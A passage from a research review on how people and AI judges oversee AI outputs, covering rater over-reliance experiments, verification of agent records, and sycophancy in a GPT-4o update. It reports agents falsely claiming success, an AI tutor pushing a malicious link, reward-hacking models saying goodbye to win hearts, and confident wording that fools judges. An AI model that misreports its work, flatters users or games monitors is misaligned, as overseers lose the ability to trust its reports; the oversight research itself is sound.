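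The researchers used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and measured accuracy on the other 952. This avoids the main statistical weakness of the earlier routing test. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the raters' majority verdict was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points (about four items) better than the AI alone and too small a gain to distinguish from chance. The researchers had planned for an effect as large as the one in the fact-checking study, and they estimate that their experiment had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw.

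People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect routing rule could have gained far more than 0.4 points. But the AI's confidence poorly predicted which items these were. On the items about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On the items where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and the majority verdict of unassisted raters was right 35.2% of the time, so sending all of those items to people would have lowered accuracy.

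The researchers tried two kinds of help on the low-confidence items. In the first, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 122 test items.

| | No help | Two suggested answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| AI's main answer wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |
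| All items | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

The improvement is statistically significant only where the AI was right. Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in only 22.0% of the cases where they adopted a suggestion, compared with 28.9% of the cases where they rejected the suggestions.

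This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than the fact-checking results. Where the AI was wrong, raters did no worse with help and if anything slightly better, perhaps because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. The two improvements differ by about 12 points, with a margin of error of roughly 14, so the difference could be due to chance. People who rejected the suggestions may also have known more to begin with. The experiment shows that the help mostly let people adopt the AI's correct answers, and it gives little sign that they became better at catching its mistakes.

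Some items showed clearer signs of over-reliance. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence items, most raters were right without help but wrong after seeing two incorrect suggestions. These included judgments about humour and tedious logical expressions. On 18 other items, most assisted raters were right even though both suggestions were wrong. Raters also seemed to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

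For the second kind of help, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, asked people about the ones it was unsure about, and combined everything into a final answer. This worked well when a question needed several separate facts, but it failed on every conversation about deception. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The assisting AI divided the case into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to catch the mistake.

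### Research that strengthened belief in wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether more time and access to outside sources protect people from wrong answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. With each question, they also saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was usually, but not always, right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

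For each question, participants went through the same steps:

1. They estimated the probability of each answer without help.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and the argument for it. Half of the participants also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.
3. They revised their estimates.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching online, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

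Participants with the research guidance ended up with an accuracy of 73%, and those without it reached 74%. The difference was not statistically significant.

For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists judged that on average only 39% of the questions suggested in the guidance would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave of participants, those with guidance did significantly worse than those without, but the second wave showed no difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some people worked through the list mechanically instead of questioning the answer.

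In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research. Some treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One participant, defending a wrong answer, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." But a non-expert's failure to find a legal exception in 20 minutes is weak evidence that none exists.

The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no group that did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. Some of the wrong answers might have convinced anyone who searched the same websites. Participants also moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

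For RLHF, the growth in confidence matters as well as the final verdict. Developers sometimes give more weight to confident ratings, or ask raters to spend longer on difficult answers. Both practices could backfire if extra research makes raters surer of the mistakes they have already accepted. (People who review agents' records can show similar misplaced confidence.)

### Why simple deference is the comparison to beat

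Accepting every AI answer costs nothing, and its accuracy equals p, the share of answers that are correct. A rater who accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones is more accurate than this only if

(1 − p)(1 − f) > p(1 − t).

The left side is the share of all answers that are wrong and that she catches. The right side is the share that are correct and that she rejects. Suppose she rejects 10% of correct answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she must catch more than 30% of its mistakes to do better than deferring to it. If it is right 95% of the time, she can't do better than deferring even if she catches every mistake.

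Without this comparison, an experiment can make an assistant seem to improve human judgment when people are only copying it. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment scored 74%, less than the 75% they could have achieved with no research, but that score would look excellent if it were compared only with unassisted guesses.

Ratings that do worse than deference can still be useful for training, because the training signal depends on the gap between t and f. The extended version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), also titled *Confirmation bias*, gives enough detail about an earlier experiment to estimate both rates. In that experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions after talking with GPT-3.5. The researchers had recorded the model's initial answers beforehand, and three of the four were right.

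When the model's initial answer was wrong, people gave the right answer in 72 of 192 cases, so they failed to correct it about 62% of the time. When it was right, they agreed about 82% of the time. The gap of about 20 points between these two rates would still give training a usable signal, even though people's overall accuracy of 71% was below the model's 75%.

Some of that signal came from luck, because in 20 of the 72 successful cases the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, combined pieces of information or did both. These cases show real checking, but they make up only about a fifth of the wrong initial answers.

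### An earlier success reconsidered

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported much better results in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their participants chatted with an Anthropic model about exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and about long stories they had only five minutes to read.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
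| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

In this experiment, people clearly did better than they would have by simply accepting the model's answers. They reported that they had cross-examined the model, restarted conversations and asked for quotations they could check. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found reasons to doubt that these tactics explained the result for exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people did not consult the model at all.

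The results suggest a simpler strategy, in which people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. A rough calculation shows that this could explain their accuracy with the model's help. Each question had four options, so someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to get 57.2% right, which was the unassisted accuracy. If that person instead deferred to the model on the other 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those, their total would be about 76%, close to the actual 75.4%.

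The calculation assumes that people can tell which questions they can answer correctly, and that the model is equally accurate on those questions and the rest. It shows that the strategy could explain the result, but it doesn't show that people used it. The transcripts don't settle this either, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, whether or not questioning the model helps.

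The explanation also fits the stories less well. The same calculation predicts about 72%, almost five points below the actual result, and the reanalysis found no link between longer conversations and errors on the stories. People could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the text, which resembles the evidence-only help for fact-checkers.

Both strategies may help today. Answering from one's own knowledge is useful only while people know things that the model does not, but checking a quotation can remain useful with a much stronger model, provided that the passage settles the question.

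### Arguments for both answers

An assistant that argues for both possible answers gives raters no single verdict to defer to. In the earlier experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues had half of the participants read a short argument for each answer before talking with the model. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test of whether the arguments improved accuracy more than conversation alone showed no significant effect.

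Participants who read both arguments did better when the model's initial answer was wrong. This effect matters most for the false positive rate, but the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test. The same participants' probability estimates were less accurate overall, which suggests that the arguments did not simply make them better judges.

Jain and colleagues included a similar condition, in which fact-checkers saw one full output arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. This produced no significant over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the assistant was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% of unassisted raters. The two outputs together were twice as long as any other kind of help, so people may have ignored them. The assistant also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides.

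### How the designs differ

These experiments differ in ways that affect how far their results apply to rating work.

| Study | Items | How often the AI was right | Raters | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Sentences from answers to real users | 87.7%; 60.5% on the low-confidence set | Online participants, later with practice | Majority of three trained fact-checkers |
| Xu and colleagues | Items from existing test sets, chosen partly because AI outperforms lay people | 68.9%; 37.7% on the low-confidence test set | Online participants with experience of evaluating AI | Mostly published answers |
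| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | Specialist questions that are hard for lay people | 75% | 106 freelancers | Answers written or verified by experts |
| Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions and long stories | 57% to 59% when asked directly | Ten contractors, with the two best excluded | Published answers |

The choice of questions largely determines what people can contribute. Bowman and colleagues used a model that was wrong on about four questions in ten, which left many mistakes for people to correct. They excluded the strongest participant in each task because the experiment was meant to represent people who know less than the model. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which let participants learn when to trust the model, but raters in real training rarely get such feedback.

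Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose topics that most participants could not judge for themselves, so their result is a warning about difficult work. They point out that it may not apply to experts or to answers that are easier to check. The fact-checking sentences were closest to ordinary chatbot use, but the detailed results on over-reliance come from the hardest seventh of them. The assistant might mislead people less often on easier sentences.

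The meaning of "unassisted" also varied between experiments. Xu and colleagues let participants search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Some raters counted as unassisted may therefore have had help, which would make the measured effect of the suggestions smaller.

The gold labels have weaknesses too. The trained fact-checkers may have shared some of the raters' blind spots. One of Xu and colleagues' sets tests whether an agent secretly pursues a harmful second task, but its labels depended on whether the agent had completed that task. A record of a failed attempt could therefore be labeled innocent, and a rater who noticed the attempt would lose a point.

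The benefits of AI help can outweigh the harm from over-reliance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a claim. Without help, reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked. With help, they caught most of its mistakes and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unassisted reviewers got right, but they gained more from adopting correct ones. It may be easier to check a defined legal requirement against documents than to check a surgeon's decision against the web.

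## Experiments in which people and AI judges review agents' records

When an AI agent books a trip or edits a spreadsheet, it leaves a record that a reviewer can check. But the record may run to a hundred steps, and the agent writes much of it. Researchers have tested which parts of the record help people and AI judges notice failed runs, and whether inspecting the finished work directly is better.

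### What a reviewer can be shown

| What the reviewer sees | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | An answer to the wrong question, an admitted failure | A false claim of success, an invented figure |
| Summaries of the steps | A missing step, a poor choice of source | A sensible step that the agent carried out wrongly |
| Full log of actions and results | A failed command, lookups where the task needed a change | A change that did not last, an error lost in a long log |
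| Screenshots | The wrong product in a basket, a claim that no visited page supports | Unsaved edits, collapsed panels, background settings |
| Resulting files or databases | A missing refund, a value in the wrong cell | A lucky guess, a rule broken along the way |

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates attested evidence, which comes from observing the state of the task, from asserted evidence, which records what the agent intended or claimed. A file containing the requested text is attested evidence that the agent saved the text. The agent's message that it saved the file is only asserted evidence, although it may suggest where to look.

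Screenshots can expose answers that the agent never checked. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave agents 220 tasks on real websites. One agent, asked how the health site WebMD describes burnout, gave a confident account, but its screenshots showed only a search page with loosely related results. An agent based on Google's Gemini appeared to succeed on 83.2% of the tasks, but its screenshots fully supported its answers on only 48.6%. In 12.7% of tasks it gave a successful-looking answer without having seen the necessary evidence, and in another 21.8% it saw the evidence but added claims that went beyond it. An unsupported answer can still be correct, so the gap between 83.2% and 48.6% doesn't measure how often the agent was wrong.

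### Three studies of people reviewing a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the agent's plan or take over its browser. Of the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 failed at putting a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 at listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 at comparing the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed,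 but none worked out the correct answer. These counts measure how well a person and an agent did together, so they are not false positive rates.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run, with the original record still available:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation display gave a short written justification, with links to screenshots.
- The specification listed the task's requirements, marked those the agent had met, and listed the assumptions it had made.

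For each display, participants judged two wrong results and one right one.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong results | Correct verdicts on right results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict. Participants therefore accepted at most 61% of the wrong results with the flowchart and at most 35% with the specification. They used each display on different tasks and gave only about 23 verdicts on wrong results per display, so the ranking could reflect easier tasks or chance.

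Participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake, such as opening the right page and copying the wrong price. The flowchart drew the most attention to the agent's steps. The specification, which left those steps out, did not solve the problem either, because participants found it hard to follow and went back to the original record more often.

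For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the specification's requirements and assumptions to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary record. They had about five minutes per result and could use the web freely. Half the results were wrong.

The researchers report effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

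| | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results, a false positive rate of 46%, whether they used the ordinary record or the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct results, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new interface. Although they caught no more errors with the new interface, they felt surer of their verdicts.

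One likely reason is that the new interface repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete still got a green tick. The interface made asserted evidence easier to read but added no attested evidence.

The study is too small to rule out a useful improvement. With 24 wrong results per display, the difference in false positive rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Even that margin is too small, because the calculation treats several verdicts from one person as independent. The interval for the difference in speed includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. Some participants redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays.

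*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with coding agents. Developers said they distrusted summaries written by agents, so the team's system, VibeTrace, builds a structured view from recorded actions instead. In a controlled study, people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with this view than with ordinary logs, though diagnosing a failure is a different task from noticing that a plausible result is wrong.

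Outside experiments, reviewers might not read the record at all. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

### When agents falsely report success

A reviewer who reads only the closing message depends on the agent to admit failure. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a run a "false success" when the agent claims to have finished but the environment shows that it failed. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one.

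Advani analysed 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark that automatically checks the resulting state. Agents failed in 1,730 of them. They claimed success in 616 of the failures (36%), admitted failure in 753 (44%) and were unclear in the rest. These false claims of success made up about 6% of all runs. Advani classified the agents' closing messages by their wording, and the classifications matched human labels for 91.5% of a sample of 200.

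False success accounted for 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too. The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to write out reasons why the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

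On a second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. The models were older, and Advani excluded runs with no recorded status, as well as agent designs that always record success.

Five AI judges then read some of the customer-service runs. Advani measured the chance that a judge would find a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, when it did not see the closing message, and 0.58 when it did. No judge scored above 0.64, even with the full specification of the task. The judges found false successes more convincing than honest admissions of failure, which suggests that confident wording misled them.

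The judges' best score on AppWorld, 0.54, is weak evidence against them because the test compared false successes with honest failures. A judge that correctly called every run a failure would have scored 0.5. All five judges are also older than today's leading models.

### Choosing which runs to review

A simple text classifier was much better than the best AI judge at selecting suspicious customer-service runs for human review. It learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs distinguish false successes from real ones. If reviewers could check 5%, 10% or 20% of runs, the classifier's choices would include 51%, 72% or 89% of the false successes, compared with 6%, 13% or 25% for the AI judge's choices.

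The comparison is not quite fair because false successes were more common in the judge's test. The precision Advani reports for each method implies that they made up about 45% of runs there, compared with about 7% in the classifier's test. At 45%, even a perfect judge that selected a tenth of the runs could find only about 22% of the false successes. Adjusting the judge's results to a 7% share raises the proportion it finds from 13% to roughly 16%, so the classifier still finds more than four times the judge's share.

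Suppose that 70 of 1,000 runs are false successes, the rest are real successes, and reviewers have time to check 100. A random selection would contain about 7 false successes, the judge's selection 11 and the classifier's 50. Reviewers would still have to recognise each one, and half of the classifier's selections would be false alarms. They would also still need random checks to measure the error rate, as the earlier sampling arithmetic shows.

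The classifier depends heavily on familiar wording. On new tasks from the same domains, it scored 0.83 on the measure used for the judges, but a classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored about 0.67. A simpler version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 after training on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. A policy rewarded for not being flagged by the classifier could also learn to change its wording.

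### What screenshots and process scores add

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 agent runs on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run after reading its whole record, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 11% of the failed runs, while GPT-4o accepted 31%. On 284 harder runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on, these rates rose to 30% and 83%.

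Varying the number of final screenshots from one to 16 changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no clear trend. Removing the written record of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. The judges needed that text, but it also exposed them to the agent's false claims. Adding more judges barely helped, because they tended to misjudge the same runs.

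A verifier can make better use of screenshots by looking for evidence on one requirement at a time. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built their Universal Verifier this way:

1. It writes a list of requirements from the task alone, before it sees the run.
2. It scores how relevant every screenshot is to each requirement, and examines the most relevant ones.
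3. It scores the run from the agent's actions, then again from the screenshots, which override the agent's claims.
4. It looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra purchase, and judges whether the user got what they asked for.

The table compares its verdicts on outcomes with human labels for two sets of runs, alongside two earlier AI judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge.

| Verifier and model | Wrong runs accepted, first set | Right runs rejected, first set | Wrong runs accepted, second set | Right runs rejected, second set |
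|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With the newer model, the older judges accepted fewer wrong runs but rejected more right ones. The Universal Verifier had a lower false positive rate with the same model. The researchers refined it on the first set, so the 8% from the second set, which outside annotators labelled, is probably more reliable.

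The verifier also gives a process score, the share of available points that the agent earned for carrying out the relevant parts of the task. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The process score helps developers avoid penalizing agents for obstacles they can't control. But if developers treated a high process score as success, they would repeat the mistake of the participants who trusted a result because the steps behind it looked reasonable.

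The annotators of the second set first judged the runs on their own and then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, which suggests the verifier found failures they had missed. But there are no independent gold labels for checking how many of the changes were correct, and some annotators may have deferred to the verifier.

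### Inspecting the finished work

Small mistakes can be almost invisible on screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) gives the example of an agent that types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. Programs that read the application's state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while an AI judge that read the agent's record matched them on 95.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VAGEN, a verifier that starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it looks at earlier screenshots and then examines the computer itself by running commands or opening applications. The paper compares VAGEN with judges that had less evidence, using the same AI model for all of them and human evaluation as the gold label. The false positive rates below are derived from the published precision,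 recall and accuracy on desktop tasks attempted by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Evidence | Right runs accepted | Wrong runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73% | About 24% |
| Final screenshot and all actions | 77% | About 15% |
| Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 90% | About 25% |
| VAGEN, with live inspection | 95% | About 11% |

In this comparison, the judge with more screenshots recognised more of the successful runs but also accepted more failures. VAGEN did better on both counts. It differed from the other judges in other ways besides its access to the computer. But when Cui and colleagues removed its tools for live inspection, its agreement with the benchmark's automatic checks fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, so live inspection accounted for part of its advantage.

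A verifier with access to the finished work can still judge it wrongly if it looks in the wrong place. The VeriCUA study by Sun and colleagues compared three methods of verification that used the same AI model. In the first, a judge saw the recorded run. In the second, the model wrote programs to inspect the result of each task. The third, the study's own verifier, explores the application before choosing which screens, files or databases to inspect, and accepts a requirement as met only on attested evidence.

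| Verifier | Wrong runs accepted, phone tasks | Right runs accepted, phone tasks | Wrong runs accepted, desktop tasks | Right runs accepted, desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of the recorded run | 15.4% | 69.7% | 27.9% | 75.0% |
| AI-written checking program | 16.9% | 84.8% | 25.9% | 78.1% |
| VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 13.9% | 71.3% |

The checking programs accepted about as many failed runs as the judge did, even though they could inspect the result. VeriCUA roughly halved the false positive rate, but it left 18% of phone runs and 22% of desktop runs undecided, and the table counts those as rejections. That helps explain why it accepted fewer successful desktop runs than the other two methods.

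Official checks of the end state, which supplied the gold labels for VeriCUA, also make mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that such checks wrongly rejected acceptable work in 8 of 57 sampled runs on the desktop benchmark OSWorld and 5 of 23 on the web benchmark WebArena. It found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs on WorkArena. Wrong gold labels can make a good verifier look worse than it is. When Cui and colleagues replaced the automatic checks with human evaluation, the share of VAGEN's accepted runs that counted as correct rose from 79.2% to 94.0%.

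An agent can also break the rules and still reach a correct end state. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that agents violated required procedures, for example by skipping policy checks, in 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. A reviewer needs the log as well as the database to catch these violations.

### Training an agent on better-informed verdicts

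Cui and colleagues also tested whether better verdicts produce a better agent. They trained a small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on 6,000 computer tasks, with a different verifier supplying the reward each time. Before this training, the model succeeded on 22.4% of the desktop test tasks. Training on VAGEN's verdicts raised this to 34.3%, 3.8 points more than training with the next-best verifier, which could also inspect the computer. Verifiers limited to the recorded run produced smaller gains, although those that saw many screenshots did better than those that saw only the final one.

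This is direct evidence that fuller observation can improve training, but the verdicts came from an AI model, and none of these studies trained an agent on human ratings made with fuller records. Cui and colleagues also didn't measure whether the trained agent's remaining failures had become more convincing, so its higher success rate doesn't show whether people would accept a smaller share of its wrong results.

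### More information and independent information

*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) explains why a better reading of the screen cannot remove every error. A screen that looks the same after success and failure poses the same problem as the silent installation log that made deceptive inflation possible: a judge cannot accept the successes without also accepting some of the failures. Removing these errors requires a separate reading of the true state, R, that satisfies

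I(Y; R | S) > 0,

where Y is whether the run succeeded and S is the screen. The left side measures how much R reduces our uncertainty about Y when we already know S. A summary written from the screen alone scores zero, however clear it is.

Suppose that 80% of the runs that end with the message "Saved" did save the file. If a reviewer trusts the message, 20% of the runs she accepts are failures, and seeing more screenshots of the same message wouldn't change that. Now suppose she also opens the file, and that this check gives the right result 95% of the time for both successes and failures. If she accepts only runs that pass, she accepts 5% of the failures, and only about 1.3% of the runs she accepts are failures.

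Checking every step also makes it more likely that a good run will be stopped by mistake. If a checker wrongly stops a good run 2% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, it will stop 64% of good runs that take 50 steps. Checking only the two steps that change a stored record, with the same error rate, would stop about 4%. *Screenshots Are Not State* argues that checking only those steps misses no lasting errors, because the other steps leave the stored state unchanged.

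Some tasks leave no stored result to inspect. The comparison of aquarium prices changes nothing in a database, so a reviewer who wants independent evidence has to open the aquarium's price page instead of reading the agent's account of it. Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could check sources this way for similar questions, but they had only about five minutes per result and accepted almost half of the wrong ones.

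## Evidence from AI systems in use

OpenAI tested critiques on ratings that its contractors had already produced in their ordinary work. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT, their critic for computer code, critique a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When a critique named a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

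The re-review turned up hundreds of errors. Most of the tasks did not involve code, so the critic was useful outside the field it had trained for.

### Why 24% and 6% are hard to compare

The critic chose which answers the first group reviewed, but it did not choose the second group's. The first group also read an argument against each answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding errors.

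Either difference could explain the whole gap. Suppose the critic flagged a quarter of the flawless answers, including every one that an unaided second rater would have marked down. Unaided raters would then have marked down 24% of the flagged answers too, and reading the critique would have had no effect. If the critic flagged nearly all the answers, unaided raters would have marked down about 6% of them, and reading the critique would explain nearly all the difference. McAleese and colleagues do not report the flagged share alongside these results.

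The re-review also lacked gold labels to separate real flaws from false alarms that reviewers believed. Reviewers did not simply defer to the critic, since they substantially marked down only about a quarter of the flagged answers. A cleaner test would give the same flagged answers to two groups, one with critiques and one without, and have experts settle the disagreements.

Both figures describe only answers that a rater had accepted, so neither is a false positive rate (f). Suppose that 6% of accepted answers really are wrong and that raters accept 95% of correct ones. Then f is about 55% if the model is right 90% of the time, but about 9% if it is right 60% of the time.

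The method is still a good way to choose answers for a second review when only a limited number can be reviewed. A hundred reviews of flagged answers would produce about 24 serious markdowns, compared with 6 from a hundred unaided reviews of unselected answers. Starting with the critiques that the reward model scored highest improved the yield further and reduced the number of invented problems. But a developer would also have to review some unflagged answers to find out what the critic misses.

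### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment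 was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

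The user test was poorly suited to catching the fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. A model that had learned in training to win clicks by agreeing with people would also do well in a test that counted the same clicks. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they offered more independent evidence because the testers were judging the model's behaviour instead of seeking its advice.

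The episode also shows the weakness of ratings given before anyone knows the consequences. Someone who asks whether to send an angry resignation letter may click thumbs-up on an encouraging reply, send the letter and regret it a week later. The thumbs-up stays in the training data with no link to the regret. Hindsight feedback would ask for the rating after that week. In its first account, OpenAI promised a related change, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. But a person can stay satisfied for months with an assistant that confirms a false belief, so measuring long-term satisfaction doesn't replace checking whether the advice was right.

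OpenAI promised several other changes:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its other tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

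In the hands-on tests that OpenAI calls "spot checks", experts give their impressions of how a model behaves rather than compare sampled answers with verified truth. OpenAI made the promises within days of the withdrawal, so the accounts contain no evidence of whether the changes worked.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. The accounts also do not report how many wrong answers users accepted. They do show that users' approval in a live test can look good while a model behaves in ways its developer rejects.

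### How users differ from paid raters

Paid raters have instructions, some time to check the answer and a reason to look for faults. Users know better than any rater what they wanted, but they often asked because they didn't know the answer. Users also choose whether to give feedback, and most don't.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart, a reaction that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Responses without a heart counted as negative examples, although most users had probably never considered giving one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a different weight on the predicted hearts. All three were also trained on a safety reward and a helpfulness reward based on paid annotators' comparisons.

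| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Users often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained model therefore began saying goodbye to people who had not finished talking. Users also tended not to reward refusals, even appropriate ones, so the reward model sometimes penalised these responses. The team relied on the separate safety reward to counter this.

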